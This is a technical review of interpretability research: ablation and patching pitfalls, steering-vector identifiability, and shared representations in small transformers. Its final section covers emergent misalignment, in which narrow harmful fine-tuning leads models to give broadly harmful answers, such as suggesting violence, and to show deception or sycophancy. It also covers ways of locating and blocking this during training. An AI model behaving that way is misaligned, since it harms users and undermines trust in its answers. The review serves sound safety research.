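Ablation tests whether a subspace is necessary for the output, and patching tests whether it is sufficient. A subspace can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose two directions hold copies of the same signal, and later layers respond to whichever is stronger. Removing one copy doesn't change the output, because either copy is enough alone. An ablation that leaves the output unchanged is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You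 Are Looking for?*, also cite evidence that some normally inactive components take over when others are ablated.

Whether a subspace is sufficient depends on how much of the activation outside it is kept. When Tang and colleagues patched their concept subspace, the rest of the activation still came from a run on the same query. Kean and Boix-Adsera used a stricter test, replacing everything outside the subspace with an average.

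### Replacing with zero or with the mean

An ablation has to put something in place of the part it removes. If the columns of Q are the directions to remove and μ is the average activation, the two usual choices are

zero replacement: h − QQᵀh

mean replacement: h − QQᵀ(h − μ)

Let V be the total variance of the activations along the removed directions. Mean replacement moves the activation by an average squared distance of V, which reflects differences between inputs. Zero replacement increases this average by ‖Qᵀμ‖², which is the same for every input because it depends only on the mean activation μ and the removed directions.

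For a coordinate with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, these distances are 1 and 101. Zero is ten standard deviations from the average, so later layers may never have received a similar value during training.

Shao and colleagues used zero replacement, so a nearly constant signal like this could explain why performance fell on so many tasks. They also compared the shared directions with others that had the same energy (average squared length), but matching energy doesn't solve the problem. The coordinate above has an energy of 101, which is also the total energy of 101 coordinates that each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Setting the single coordinate to zero takes it far outside its normal range, but zero is the average value of each of the others. The control with 1,843 directions could have spread the change across many coordinates in this way.

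In another control, Shao and colleagues used the same number of non-shared directions and matched the energy by subtracting more than the whole component. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 47.8%, compared with 21.7% when they removed the shared directions. But when they multiplied both subtractions by 1.5, accuracy was 24.0% for the control and 21.0% for the shared directions. A large enough change along non-shared directions therefore lowers accuracy almost as much.

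Mean replacement is milder, but it can also produce unnatural activations. If a coordinate is 1 for valid arguments and −1 for invalid ones, its average is 0, a value it never takes. The average also depends on the text used to compute it. Kean and Boix-Adsera averaged over every token position in neutral text, which may give a different value from the usual activation at the end of a logic prompt.

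Unnatural activations are more likely to falsely suggest that a subspace is necessary than that it is sufficient, because damaging a model rarely makes it answer correctly. For example, damage can't explain why logic accuracy stayed high when Kean and Boix-Adsera kept only one or two dimensions.

### Effects through an unused direction

Patching has a different weakness, which Makelov and colleagues call an interpretability illusion. To patch along a direction v of length one, an experimenter changes the activation h to

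h + (v·g − v·h)v

where g is the activation from the other run, called the donor.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, a and b, and the output equals b. Inputs change only a, and every activation is (1, 0) or (−1, 0), so the output is always 0. Let h = (−1, 0), g = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1)/√2. The projections v·g and v·h are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the patch adds √2v = (1, 1) to h. The result is (0, 1), and the output changes from 0 to 1.

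The output changed even though b never carried information about the input. Patching a alone, b alone or the whole activation would have left the output at 0. Patching the diagonal direction changes the output because that direction is correlated with the input through a and can affect the output through b. Makelov and colleagues call directions like a causally disconnected, because changing them never affects the output, and directions like b dormant, because they affect the output only when given an unusual value.

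The MLP layers in transformers have many dimensions in which this effect can arise. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on later layers.

Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in a task where a sentence names two people and repeats one name, and the model should continue with the other. They studied the perceptron in layer 8, which earlier work had found contributed little to this task, and used gradient descent to find a direction in it along which patching would favour the repeated name. They then measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

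| Part patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| Whole perceptron activation | −8% |
| Learned direction in the perceptron | 46.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

Patching the learned direction in the perceptron had a large effect, although patching the whole perceptron had almost none. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of this effect. After a similar correction, the direction in the residual stream still produced a reduction of 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues conclude that patching in the residual stream is less prone to the illusion.

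They also show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the model's weights. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact at a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet this definition of an illusion. They also argue that the practical examples are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

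A small network from the original paper supports the first objection. It converts an input x into the activation (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third. Since the second coordinate is 0, the output equals the third coordinate, x. But patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves the third coordinate unchanged, has exactly the same effect on the output as patching the third coordinate.

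The third coordinate also meets the definition of an illusion, because its direction is the sum of two perpendicular parts:

(0, 0, 1) = (1, −1, 2)/3 + (−1, 1, 1)/3

The first part has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−1) + 2 = 0. The second is dormant, because its inner product with (x, 0, x) is zero for every x. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the middle layer can swap the roles of the two directions.

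The objection is weaker for the perceptron in GPT-2, where patching the whole activation had almost no effect. It could still hold if the perceptron contained two real signals that normally cancel. In the two-coordinate example, patching along (1, −1)/√2 changes the output to −1, which cancels the effect of the other diagonal. Makelov and colleagues argue that such cancelling pairs probably exist in every perceptron between two communicating parts of a network, and think it implausible that all of them represent real signals.

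The three-coordinate network also shows a limit of combining ablation with retention, as Kean and Boix-Adsera did. Assume x averages zero, so that replacing it with zero is the same as replacing it with its mean.

| Direction | Output if only this direction remains | Output without this direction |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | x | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | x | 0 |

The two directions are perpendicular, yet each appears both necessary and sufficient. A search that uses gradient descent to preserve the output could find either one.

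### Different directions, same behaviour

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue more generally that one can't identify a unique steering direction from a model's behaviour. Adding a small vector v to an activation changes the scores for possible next tokens by about Jv, where J is the matrix of rates at which each score changes with each coordinate of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero v₀, then adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves the effect the same to a first approximation, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v in this sense.

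This argument requires a vector v₀ that has no effect on any token's score. Such a vector might not exist, because the vocabulary is usually much larger than the number of coordinates. J also differs between prompts, so the same v₀ would have to satisfy the equation for every prompt.

A weaker version of the claim holds without either condition. Suppose the researcher measures only one property of the output, such as its formality. For a given prompt, let g be the gradient of the formality score with respect to the coordinates. Adding any v₀ perpendicular to g leaves the score unchanged to first order. In d dimensions, there are d − 1 independent choices of v₀, and when d is large, a random vector is usually close to perpendicular to g.

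Venkatesh and Kurapath tested formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each trait, they made a steering vector by averaging the difference in activations across 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. Adding a random vector perpendicular to it changed the trait scores by only about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. In a second test, steering vectors from two different methods had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, but their trait scores differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.

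Neither test is decisive. The random vectors in the first test had length one, but the method doesn't fix the length of the steering vector. If the steering vector was much longer, adding a random vector hardly changed it. Similar trait scores in the second test could also mean that neither vector had much effect.

The models' full outputs were not equivalent. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector, the scores for possible next tokens moved 85–105% as far as they had under steering itself in Qwen, and 54–84% as far in Llama.

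The researchers point out that this change was 27–53% smaller than the difference between steering with the original vector and steering with a random one of the same length. But two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart, so the ratio of the change to the difference would be about 1/√2, or 0.71, if the model responded equally to every direction. In Qwen the ratio was 0.67 to 0.73, so this comparison gives no evidence that the perpendicular vectors had an unusually small effect.

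### The limit set by 200 prompts

Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimated how many directions have no effect on behaviour. They calculated the covariance of activations from 200 prompts and counted its singular values above 0.01. They call this count the effective rank, although it differs from the entropy-based measure of the same name. The count was 57 to 63 in Llama, which has 4,096 dimensions, and 116 to 139 in Qwen, which has 2,048.

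After centring, 200 activations can span at most 199 dimensions. All the counts are below this limit, so the sample size doesn't directly determine them. But at least 3,897 dimensions in Llama and 1,849 in Qwen would have had zero variance in this sample whatever the model was like, and these make up most of the apparently unused space. The counts could also rise with more prompts or a lower threshold, so the calculation needs repeating with several thousand prompts.

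Covariance measures how much activations vary in each direction, not whether changing them affects the output, and more data would not fix this. In the two-coordinate example, activations never vary along b, so this method would classify b as having no effect, even though it is the only coordinate that affects the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't check whether the low-variance directions are the ones that leave the output unchanged.

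The weaker conclusion still holds, and it affects comparisons between tasks. If many directions have the same effect, two searches for the same task may return different subspaces, so a large angle between the subspaces for translation and logic wouldn't show that the tasks use different mechanisms. To interpret that angle, researchers would first need to repeat each task's search from different starting points and measure how much the resulting subspaces vary.

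### Controls in the main studies

The table compares the controls in three of the main intervention studies. For Tang and colleagues, it covers their main experiments on factual relations.

| Control | Shao and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | Kean and Boix-Adsera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other subspaces of matched size | Yes | Yes | No |
| Other subspaces of matched energy | Yes | No | No |
| Mean replacement | No | Not applicable (patching) | Yes |
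| Held-out tasks | Yes | No | New wordings and a related deduction task |
| Changed answer labels | Yes | No | Only on MMLU |
| Donor activations from other tasks | Yes | Yes, from other relations | No |

Shao and colleagues' controls support the conclusion that many tasks, including held-out ones, depend more on the shared directions than on other directions with the same energy. Without mean replacement, the ablations don't show that the tasks depend on how activations vary along the shared directions, because the tasks may need only a constant value there.

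Tang and colleagues can conclude that patching their subspace is enough to change the model's answer, because patching random and unrelated subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. Patching the whole activation also changed the answer, so the layer did carry relevant information. However, the donor activations may have carried the answer itself, so the results don't establish that the subspace represents the relation.

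Another conclusion that still holds is that one or two dimensions can support judgements of validity, and that removing them selectively disables those judgements. Kean and Boix-Adsera didn't report removing random subspaces of the same size, but this is a minor gap, since removing 48 random directions hardly affected Llama-2. It would be more useful to change the labels on the logic task itself. Their results don't show that the subspace is unique, or that the model's reasoning takes place inside it.

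## Whether convergence predicts transfer in models trained on known tasks

Large language models learn from text that isn't sorted into tasks, so it is hard to tell whether learning one task helped a model learn another. Several groups avoid this problem by training small transformers on tasks they designed. These researchers know the hidden quantities that determine every answer, choose which tasks each model learns, and can add new facts later to see which tasks benefit.

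### Seven tasks about one map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built seven tasks from the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. Each city has a random ID number, and the model never receives the coordinates. It learns only from questions and answers, such as the distance between city 865 and city 4879. In four of the other tasks, the model must give the compass direction from one city to another, the angle formed by three cities, the area formed by three cities, or the perimeter of a polygon. In the last two, it must determine whether a city lies inside a polygon or whether two line segments cross.

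Park trained separate six-layer transformers on single tasks, pairs and triples, then used CKA to compare how they arranged the same cities. The single-task models arranged the cities quite differently from one another. The distance task produced thread-like shapes, the angle task a sheet and the compass task separate clusters. CKA between these models was as low as 0.48, and the distance model was the least like the others. Even so, a linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from most of these models.

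Models trained on two tasks were much more alike. In the later layers, average CKA was about 0.85 even between models with no task in common, such as one trained on distance and area and another trained on angle and compass direction. Training on three tasks gave about the same score.

Similar inputs can inflate CKA, but the single-task models processed the same cities and scored lower, so the increase must come from the training. Small-sample bias is also minor, because unrelated activations would score only about 0.05 with this many cities, by Murphy and colleagues' approximation. Longer training can't explain the increase either, because every model trained on 42 million examples in total, although models trained on two tasks received twice as many distinct examples.

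These scores compare different models, so they don't measure convergence between tasks within one model. But one result shows transfer during training. A model trained only on line crossings never learned the task, while models trained on it alongside any other task did. Park suggests that the other task supplied the coordinates that the crossing task needed.

### Adding a hundred invented cities

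To test transfer directly, Park trained one model on all seven tasks. The leading principal components of its activations formed a recognisable world map, and a city's activation hardly depended on the task. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean and fine-tuned the model on 100,000 examples of a single task, each involving at least one new city. A smaller set of examples without the new cities kept the model from forgetting the other tasks.

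If all seven tasks use the same map, learning a new city's position through any one of them should help with the other six. Fine-tuning on angles improved the model's answers about the new cities on every task, but fine-tuning on distances improved only its answers about distances.

Missing information can't explain this failure. A point on a plane can be located from its distances to three known cities that don't lie on one line, and each new city appeared in at least 1,000 examples on average.

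CKA between the single-task models partly predicted these results. When a model trained only on task X was more similar to one trained only on task Y, later fine-tuning on X tended to help more with Y, but Park describes this relationship as weak. CKA also gives the same score in both directions, whereas transfer was often one-sided. Tasks that spread knowledge of the new cities well tended to gain little from the others.

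Park next fine-tuned the model on each of the 21 possible pairs of tasks, expecting each pair to do as well as the better of its two tasks alone. The pairs that clearly fell short all included the distance task. In these cases, adding correct information about the new cities made the model worse at using them in other tasks. The pattern also appeared in a model with activations twice as wide, so a lack of capacity probably isn't the cause.

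To find out where the model represented the invented cities, Park trained a linear probe to predict coordinates on 4,000 of the original cities, then applied it to the invented ones. The errors were nearly ten times larger when the fine-tuning data included distances. A model trained on the invented cities from the start represented their locations as accurately as those of other cities, so the locations themselves weren't the problem.

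### How new facts can end up outside a shared map

A model can use one map for two tasks and still store new facts outside that map. Suppose each city's activation has two coordinates, x and u. The answer to an angle question is x, and the answer to a distance question is x + 3u. Every original city has u = 0, so both answers depend only on x for those cities.

A new city should be at x = 1, but its activation starts at x = 0 and u = 0. Training on angles raises x to 1 and leaves u at 0, which makes both answers correct. Training on distances changes u three times as fast as x, because u has three times as much effect on the distance answer. That answer becomes correct at x = 0.1 and u = 0.3, since 0.1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1, but the angle answer is then 0.1 instead of 1.

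In Makelov and colleagues' terms, u is a dormant direction, so no measurement of the original cities' activations would reveal this risk.

Park proposes an explanation of this kind, in which fine-tuning on distances encodes new cities in "hidden spaces" outside the map. But Park doesn't identify these spaces or establish why the distance task uses them. The two-coordinate example doesn't explain why fine-tuning on two tasks does harm, because training on both would eventually bring the city to x = 1 and u = 0.

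Park chose the training tasks, so the experiments show that changing those tasks caused the models' geometry to converge, and that the choice of fine-tuning task caused the difference in transfer. As Park points out, the link between geometry and transfer is still only correlational. Making two tasks' representations more similar might not improve transfer between them. Only the distance task stood out as divergent, so some other peculiarity of that task could be responsible for the difference in transfer.

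A further experiment could fine-tune the model on distances while preventing the new cities' activations from changing outside the map's directions. If the knowledge then spread to other tasks, that would be strong evidence that transfer had failed because of where the knowledge was stored. A second experiment could remove the map's directions and test whether the model can still answer distance questions about the original cities. If it can, the distance task may never have depended on the map.

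### Familiar tasks as mixtures of task vectors

Each of Park's questions names its task, but a model doing in-context learning has to infer the task from examples. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, by Hao Yan, Haolin Yang and Yiqiao Zhong, studies this in small transformers. In the simplest experiment, each task is a biased die, and the model predicts the next roll from the rolls so far. The other experiments use linear regression and Markov chains, which are sequences where each symbol's probabilities depend on the symbol before it.

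Yan and colleagues define a task vector as the average activation for a task in long sequences, minus the average over all tasks. They found that an activation on a familiar task is approximately

average activation + β₁θ₁ + … + βₖθₖ + a vector for the current token

where θ₁ to θₖ are the task vectors. The weights β₁ to βₖ add up to 1 and approximate the posterior probabilities of the tasks, which are their probabilities given the sequence so far.

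Suppose a model has learned about two equally common coins. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 40%. After two heads, the likelihoods are 0.8² = 0.64 for A and 0.4² = 0.16 for B, so the posterior probability of A is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.16) = 0.8. The best estimate of the chance of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72.

The two task vectors add up to zero, so they are θ for coin A and −θ for coin B. The task part of the activation is 0.8θ − 0.2θ = 0.6θ. If the next toss is a tail, the probability of A falls to 0.57 and the task part shrinks to 0.14θ. Over many tosses of coin A, the task part approaches θ.

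With three training tasks, this formula explained nearly all the variance in most layers, and the weights closely followed the exact posterior probabilities. The fit was much worse in the last two layers of the Markov model, where activations mostly encode the next-token prediction.

To test whether the models use the mixtures, Yan and colleagues replaced the mixture weights with random ones and compared the output with the prediction those weights imply. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match. In the Markov model, the divergence fell from 0.23 to 0.06 after the replacement. It was 0.14 when they swapped two of the task vectors, which leaves the plane they span unchanged. The model's output therefore depends on where each task lies within the plane, not just on the plane. Few studies of large models identify a representation this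 precisely.

### A separate subspace for novel tasks

A model that predicts by weighing up the tasks it knows can be badly wrong on a new one. Suppose a third coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the model has seen 600 heads in 1,000 tosses. Coin B is then more than ten billion times as likely as coin A, so a model that considered only coins A and B would predict heads with a probability of 0.4, and more tosses wouldn't help. A model that counted heads instead could estimate the probability as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), which gives 601/1,002, or about 0.60.

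The method a model learns depends on its training data. Yan and colleagues drew 90% of the training sequences from three main tasks and 10% from a pool of up to 1,024 minor tasks. When the pool was small, the model's predictions were closer to those of a learner that considers only the training tasks than to those of a learner that can estimate any task from the sequence, as the counting rule does. In the Markov experiment, this reversed at about 150 minor tasks.

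A larger pool of minor tasks leaves less data for each one, and the researchers conclude that this reduction, rather than the number of tasks, drives the change from relying on known tasks to using the general method. When they kept each task's share of the data constant, the model continued to rely on known tasks even with 256 minor tasks, the largest pool they could test this way. A model apparently learns the general method when it has too few examples of each task to memorise them all.

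The general method also uses different directions. With few minor tasks, much of the activation on novel tasks lay in the plane spanned by the three main task vectors, but with many minor tasks, almost none did. Low overlap would also be expected by chance, but the activations started inside the plane and left it only as the model learned to handle novel tasks.

A theorem in Yan and colleagues' paper explains part of this separation. A six-sided die has five probabilities that can vary independently, but three task vectors span only two dimensions. To predict every die accurately, the model needs activations that differ enough for later layers to produce different predictions. The theorem applies when predictions can vary in many more independent ways than the task-vector subspace has dimensions. If later layers also can't greatly magnify small differences between activations, some activations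 must lie at least a minimum distance outside that subspace. The theorem doesn't require them to leave it at right angles, so the near-orthogonality is only an experimental finding.

The researchers then tested whether each subspace is necessary. In one test, they removed the activation's component in the task-vector subspace. In another, they suppressed a perpendicular subspace, which they had found by optimisation on minor tasks. The table gives the share of the benefit from context that each change eliminated. Values above 100% mean that predictions became worse than without context.

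| Experiment | Subspace suppressed | Main tasks | Novel tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Task vectors | 211% | 12% |
| Dice | Perpendicular | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | Task vectors | 132% | 13% |
| Markov chains | Perpendicular | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | Task vectors | 84% | −1% |
| Linear regression | Perpendicular | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing random subspaces of the same dimension removed only 2–3% of the benefit. The researchers subtracted more than the whole component in the perpendicular subspace, which can push activations outside their normal range. But general damage would also have harmed the main tasks, which were almost unaffected.

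The perpendicular subspace encodes running statistics of the sequence, such as how often each number has come up. These statistics are useful for any die, so this subspace resembles a mechanism shared across tasks, while the task vectors work more like coordinates. In these models, generalisation to novel tasks depends on directions outside those that distinguish familiar tasks. A search for shared structure only among familiar task vectors would miss these directions.

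### Why many tasks can produce separate coordinates

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proved that certain multitask learners must represent the hidden quantities behind their tasks. The learner receives noisy observations of a hidden point and answers several yes-or-no questions at once, each about which side of a line the point is on.

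The proof depends on the noise. Suppose the questions are whether x > 0 and whether y > 0, and the learner's estimates of x and y each have a standard error of 0.1. The best answer to each question is a probability, which is 0.84 if the estimate is one standard error above zero and about 0.98 if it is two. Answers of 0.84 and 0.98 therefore place the estimate near (0.1, 0.2). Without noise, both answers would be 1, which would show only that x and y are positive.

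In general, a learner that gives optimal probabilities must encode its best estimate of the point if there are at least as many questions as hidden dimensions and the lines run in enough different directions. With common output functions, a linear probe can read the coordinates approximately. If the lines are random and the questions far outnumber the dimensions, the directions for the coordinates also become perpendicular. The theorem applies to any architecture.

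Most of the experiments used recurrent networks, which process a sequence by repeatedly updating one internal state. Vafidis and colleagues trained probes on points from three quarters of a plane and tested them on the remaining quarter. The probes explained 96% of the variance in position, compared with 97% for probes trained on the whole plane. Training GPT-2 transformers on as many tasks as hidden dimensions was enough for good generalisation and nearly perpendicular coordinates, while recurrent networks needed more tasks. Two other findings come only from the recurrent networks, which stored the running estimate as a stable point on a continuous sheet of such points and generalised better when extra noise was added during training.

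The theorem assumes that the learner answers all the questions at once from the same internal state. A language model usually performs one task at a time, and Vafidis and colleagues note that learning to switch between tasks typically doesn't separate the coordinates. Since Park's models also performed one task at a time, the theorem can't explain why they converged on a map. The theorem also guarantees only that a probe can read the coordinates, not that later training will place new facts along them. The map in Park's seven-task model was easy to read, but fine-tuning on distances did not add cities to it.

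Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model keeps independent quantities in separate subspaces. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, they trained transformers on sequences produced by five hidden processes running in parallel. Each token combined the outputs of all five into one arbitrary number, so nothing in the text showed that there were separate processes.

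The possible inferences about each process vary in two dimensions, so tracking the five processes separately takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while representing every combination of their states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance, compared with the 135 needed if the model had represented every combination. The subspaces for the five processes were nearly perpendicular. Larger models also strongly tended to track the processes separately, even though they had room for all 242 dimensions.

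The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. Tracking the five processes separately then loses information, because uncertainty about whether a token is genuine affects the inferences about all of them together. The models still compressed to about ten dimensions early in training, and at higher noise levels they later expanded. Shai and colleagues interpret this as an inductive bias, a built-in preference for separate representations. The conference abstract of *Transformers learn factored representations* does not use the term "inductive bias" and says only that models gradually expand to recover accuracy. This more cautious wording is easier to defend, since the separate processes may be the easiest useful structure to learn first.

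Recurrent networks showed the same tendency less consistently. Their activations were closer to separate tracking than to the alternative, but wider networks matched it less closely.

Separate subspaces could let a model learn about one process without disturbing its representations of the others, but this is untested because Shai and colleagues measured only the geometry. Shared coordinates can also reduce how much a model has to estimate from its prompt. Shen, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning*, found that transformers trained on related regression problems weight the examples in their prompts much like an ideal estimator given the shared coordinates.

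### How far the results extend to language models

Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The familiar tasks were 12 word tasks from Todd and colleagues, such as translating English into French. The novel tasks were unnatural variants, such as repeating the input word twice or spelling the answer backwards.

Each model's best layer was between 41% and 71% of the way through the model. At that layer, the subspace of the 12 task vectors explained 51% to 70% of the variance on familiar tasks. On novel tasks, it explained at most 12% in 11 of the models and 41% in the other, Gemma-3-4B. But in Gemma the same subspace also explained 38% of the variance for ordinary prose, so most of this overlap may come from a direction common to all its text.

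The figures for novel tasks may be low only because these tasks weren't among the 12 used to define the subspace. A useful control would be a familiar task left out of that set. If its activations also lay outside the subspace, the result wouldn't distinguish novel tasks from familiar ones. Yan and colleagues also didn't intervene on the pretrained models, and they describe this evidence as observational.

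The evidence that pretrained models represent posterior probabilities is weaker still. Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lists of statements by one of three personas. For one persona, the weight on its task vector rose from 0.33 with no statements to 0.95 with 128. When a list of 32 statements mixed statements by two personas, each persona's weight rose almost in proportion to its share of the list.

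A posterior probability would normally change much more sharply. Suppose each statement is three times as likely to come from its own persona as from the other. With 24 statements from one persona and 8 from the other, the odds in favour of the first would be 3¹⁶, or about 43 million to one, so its weight should be almost exactly 1. A weight that follows the proportions looks more like an average over the statements.

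Some text may not produce stable task vectors. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues hid strings of 20 balanced brackets among random tokens and treated each possible string as a separate task. In the other experiments, the task and the current token almost completely determined the activation late in a sequence. In this one, even the task and the last three brackets together explained almost none of the variance at positions where the model had to match a distant bracket. The model encoded the whole sequence of brackets so far, not a compact summary such as the number still open. The task-vector account held, however, for Markov chains where each symbol depends on up to ten earlier ones. Natural language has both local patterns and long-range nesting, so it may fit the account only in part.

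Model size also affects how many minor tasks are needed for the general method. In the Markov experiment, widening the activations from 32 to 512 dimensions raised this number from about 30 to nearly 400. Large language models may be able to memorise far more tasks before a general method becomes worthwhile, but their training text also contains many more tasks, some with very few examples. These experiments can't show which effect is stronger. None of the pretrained-model tests changed the training tasks or taught the model new facts, so they don't show whether the effects of fine-tuning a large model on one task would spread to others in the way Park measured.

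## Whether training on one task spreads through shared directions

The clearest case of training on one task spreading to others in large models is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

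Researchers usually have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The share of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found 20% of answers misaligned on eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48.

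Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate can also differ greatly in which behaviours have changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tracked eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Low rates may arise without harmful training data. *Position* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on odd aesthetic preferences made 5.9% of coherent answers misaligned.

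### One direction in many fine-tuned models

Later in 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues looked for a common direction behind the effect. They sorted a fine-tuned model's answers into aligned and misaligned ones, averaged the activations for each group at a given layer, and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction may also reflect differences in topic or style between the two groups. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that directions from models fine-tuned on different datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Removing a direction found in one model also suppressed misaligned answers in others.

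These models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a layer's original weights W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the output becomes W₀x + BAx. In the simplest case, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so the adapter adds (a·x)b to the output. Soligo and colleagues found that b was nearly orthogonal to the misalignment direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.04, although adding either vector made the model misaligned.

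Later layers could explain this. Suppose b, the misalignment direction v, and a third vector c all have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and a later layer adds 25c when either b or v is present. The two changes become b + 25c and v + 25c, and their cosine rises from 0 to 625/626. Two vectors that are perpendicular at one layer can therefore have almost the same effect at a later one.

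Fine-tuned models can also share components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model's activations towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models, whereas random rankings would share about 0.001 top-five heads on average. They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output.

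| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine questions, but the top heads clearly mattered more than random heads from the same layers.

### Why the general change is easier to learn

In 2026, Soligo and colleagues trained a model to give bad medical advice without otherwise changing, by penalising changes to its predictions on other subjects. But the general solution, in which the model also changes on other subjects, was more efficient, meaning that it fitted the training data better for a change of a given size. It was also more stable, because its fit worsened less when they perturbed it.

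A shared direction can make the general solution more efficient, as an example with two coordinates shows. Suppose the activation is (4, 1) for a medical question and (4, 0) for a financial one, and the tendency to give harmful advice is the inner product of the activation with weights w, which start at zero. Training on the medical question adds a multiple of (4, 1) to w. When w reaches (4, 1)/17, the tendency is 1 for the medical question and 16/17 for the financial one, so almost all of the effect has spread. The weights (0, 1) would produce the same effect on the medical question and none on the financial one, but would require a change about four times as large.

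Gradient descent doesn't always favour shared directions. Park's small models apparently stored new cities outside the shared map when fine-tuned on distances. For emergent misalignment, though, the general solution seems hard to avoid. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning-rate schedules and looked for pairs of runs in which one run both fitted the training data better and behaved better elsewhere. On their largest sets of questions, that run scored at most about 4 points out of 100 higher for behaviour.

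How well the model has learned a task may also affect how far training on it spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spread further between subjects on tasks that the original model did well. The paper suggests that these tasks rely on computations shared across subjects. However, the comparison covers only six synthetic tasks.

### Blocking the directions during training

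If training spreads through shared directions, blocking them during training should confine its effects. Nadaf tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using a subspace found before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers after a prompt describing a reckless speaker and after one describing a cautious speaker, then kept the four strongest directions in the activation differences for each of four subjects. The subspaces for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 by chance. But subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.80, so sharing between subjects isn't specific to the contrast between reckless and cautious speakers.

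| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning alone | 27.7% |
| Subspace removed from activations throughout training | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed throughout training | 27.5% |
| Subspace added to the original model, without fine-tuning | Up to 45.4% |

Removing the subspace only after training eliminated about a third of the misalignment. So either the fine-tuned model has other ways to express the behaviour, or the later intervention was weaker.

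The 0.0% does not clearly supply the missing causal evidence, because the intervention may have prevented the model from learning the harmful behaviour at all, in which case there was nothing to spread. The model also stopped giving bad advice on the subject of its training, and its score for the trained behaviour fell from 0.90 to 0. Nadaf points out that this score comes from the same alignment ratings, so anything that makes answers better everywhere will lower it, but this does not rule out that the model failed to learn the behaviour.

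Casademunt and colleagues (2025) also removed misalignment directions during training, but their model still learned its task, and emergent misalignment fell tenfold, according to an early draft by Hunter on the forum LessWrong. This is better evidence that the spread depends on those directions. The outcomes may differ because of the tasks. A model can write insecure code without adopting a reckless manner, but giving reckless advice may require the directions that Nadaf removed.

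In another experiment, Nadaf let activations vary freely but stopped the weights from changing along the subspace. With this restriction, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without it. The restriction may have had no effect because the trained matrices wrote along other directions and later layers converted the signal into the blocked subspace, as in the example with b and c.

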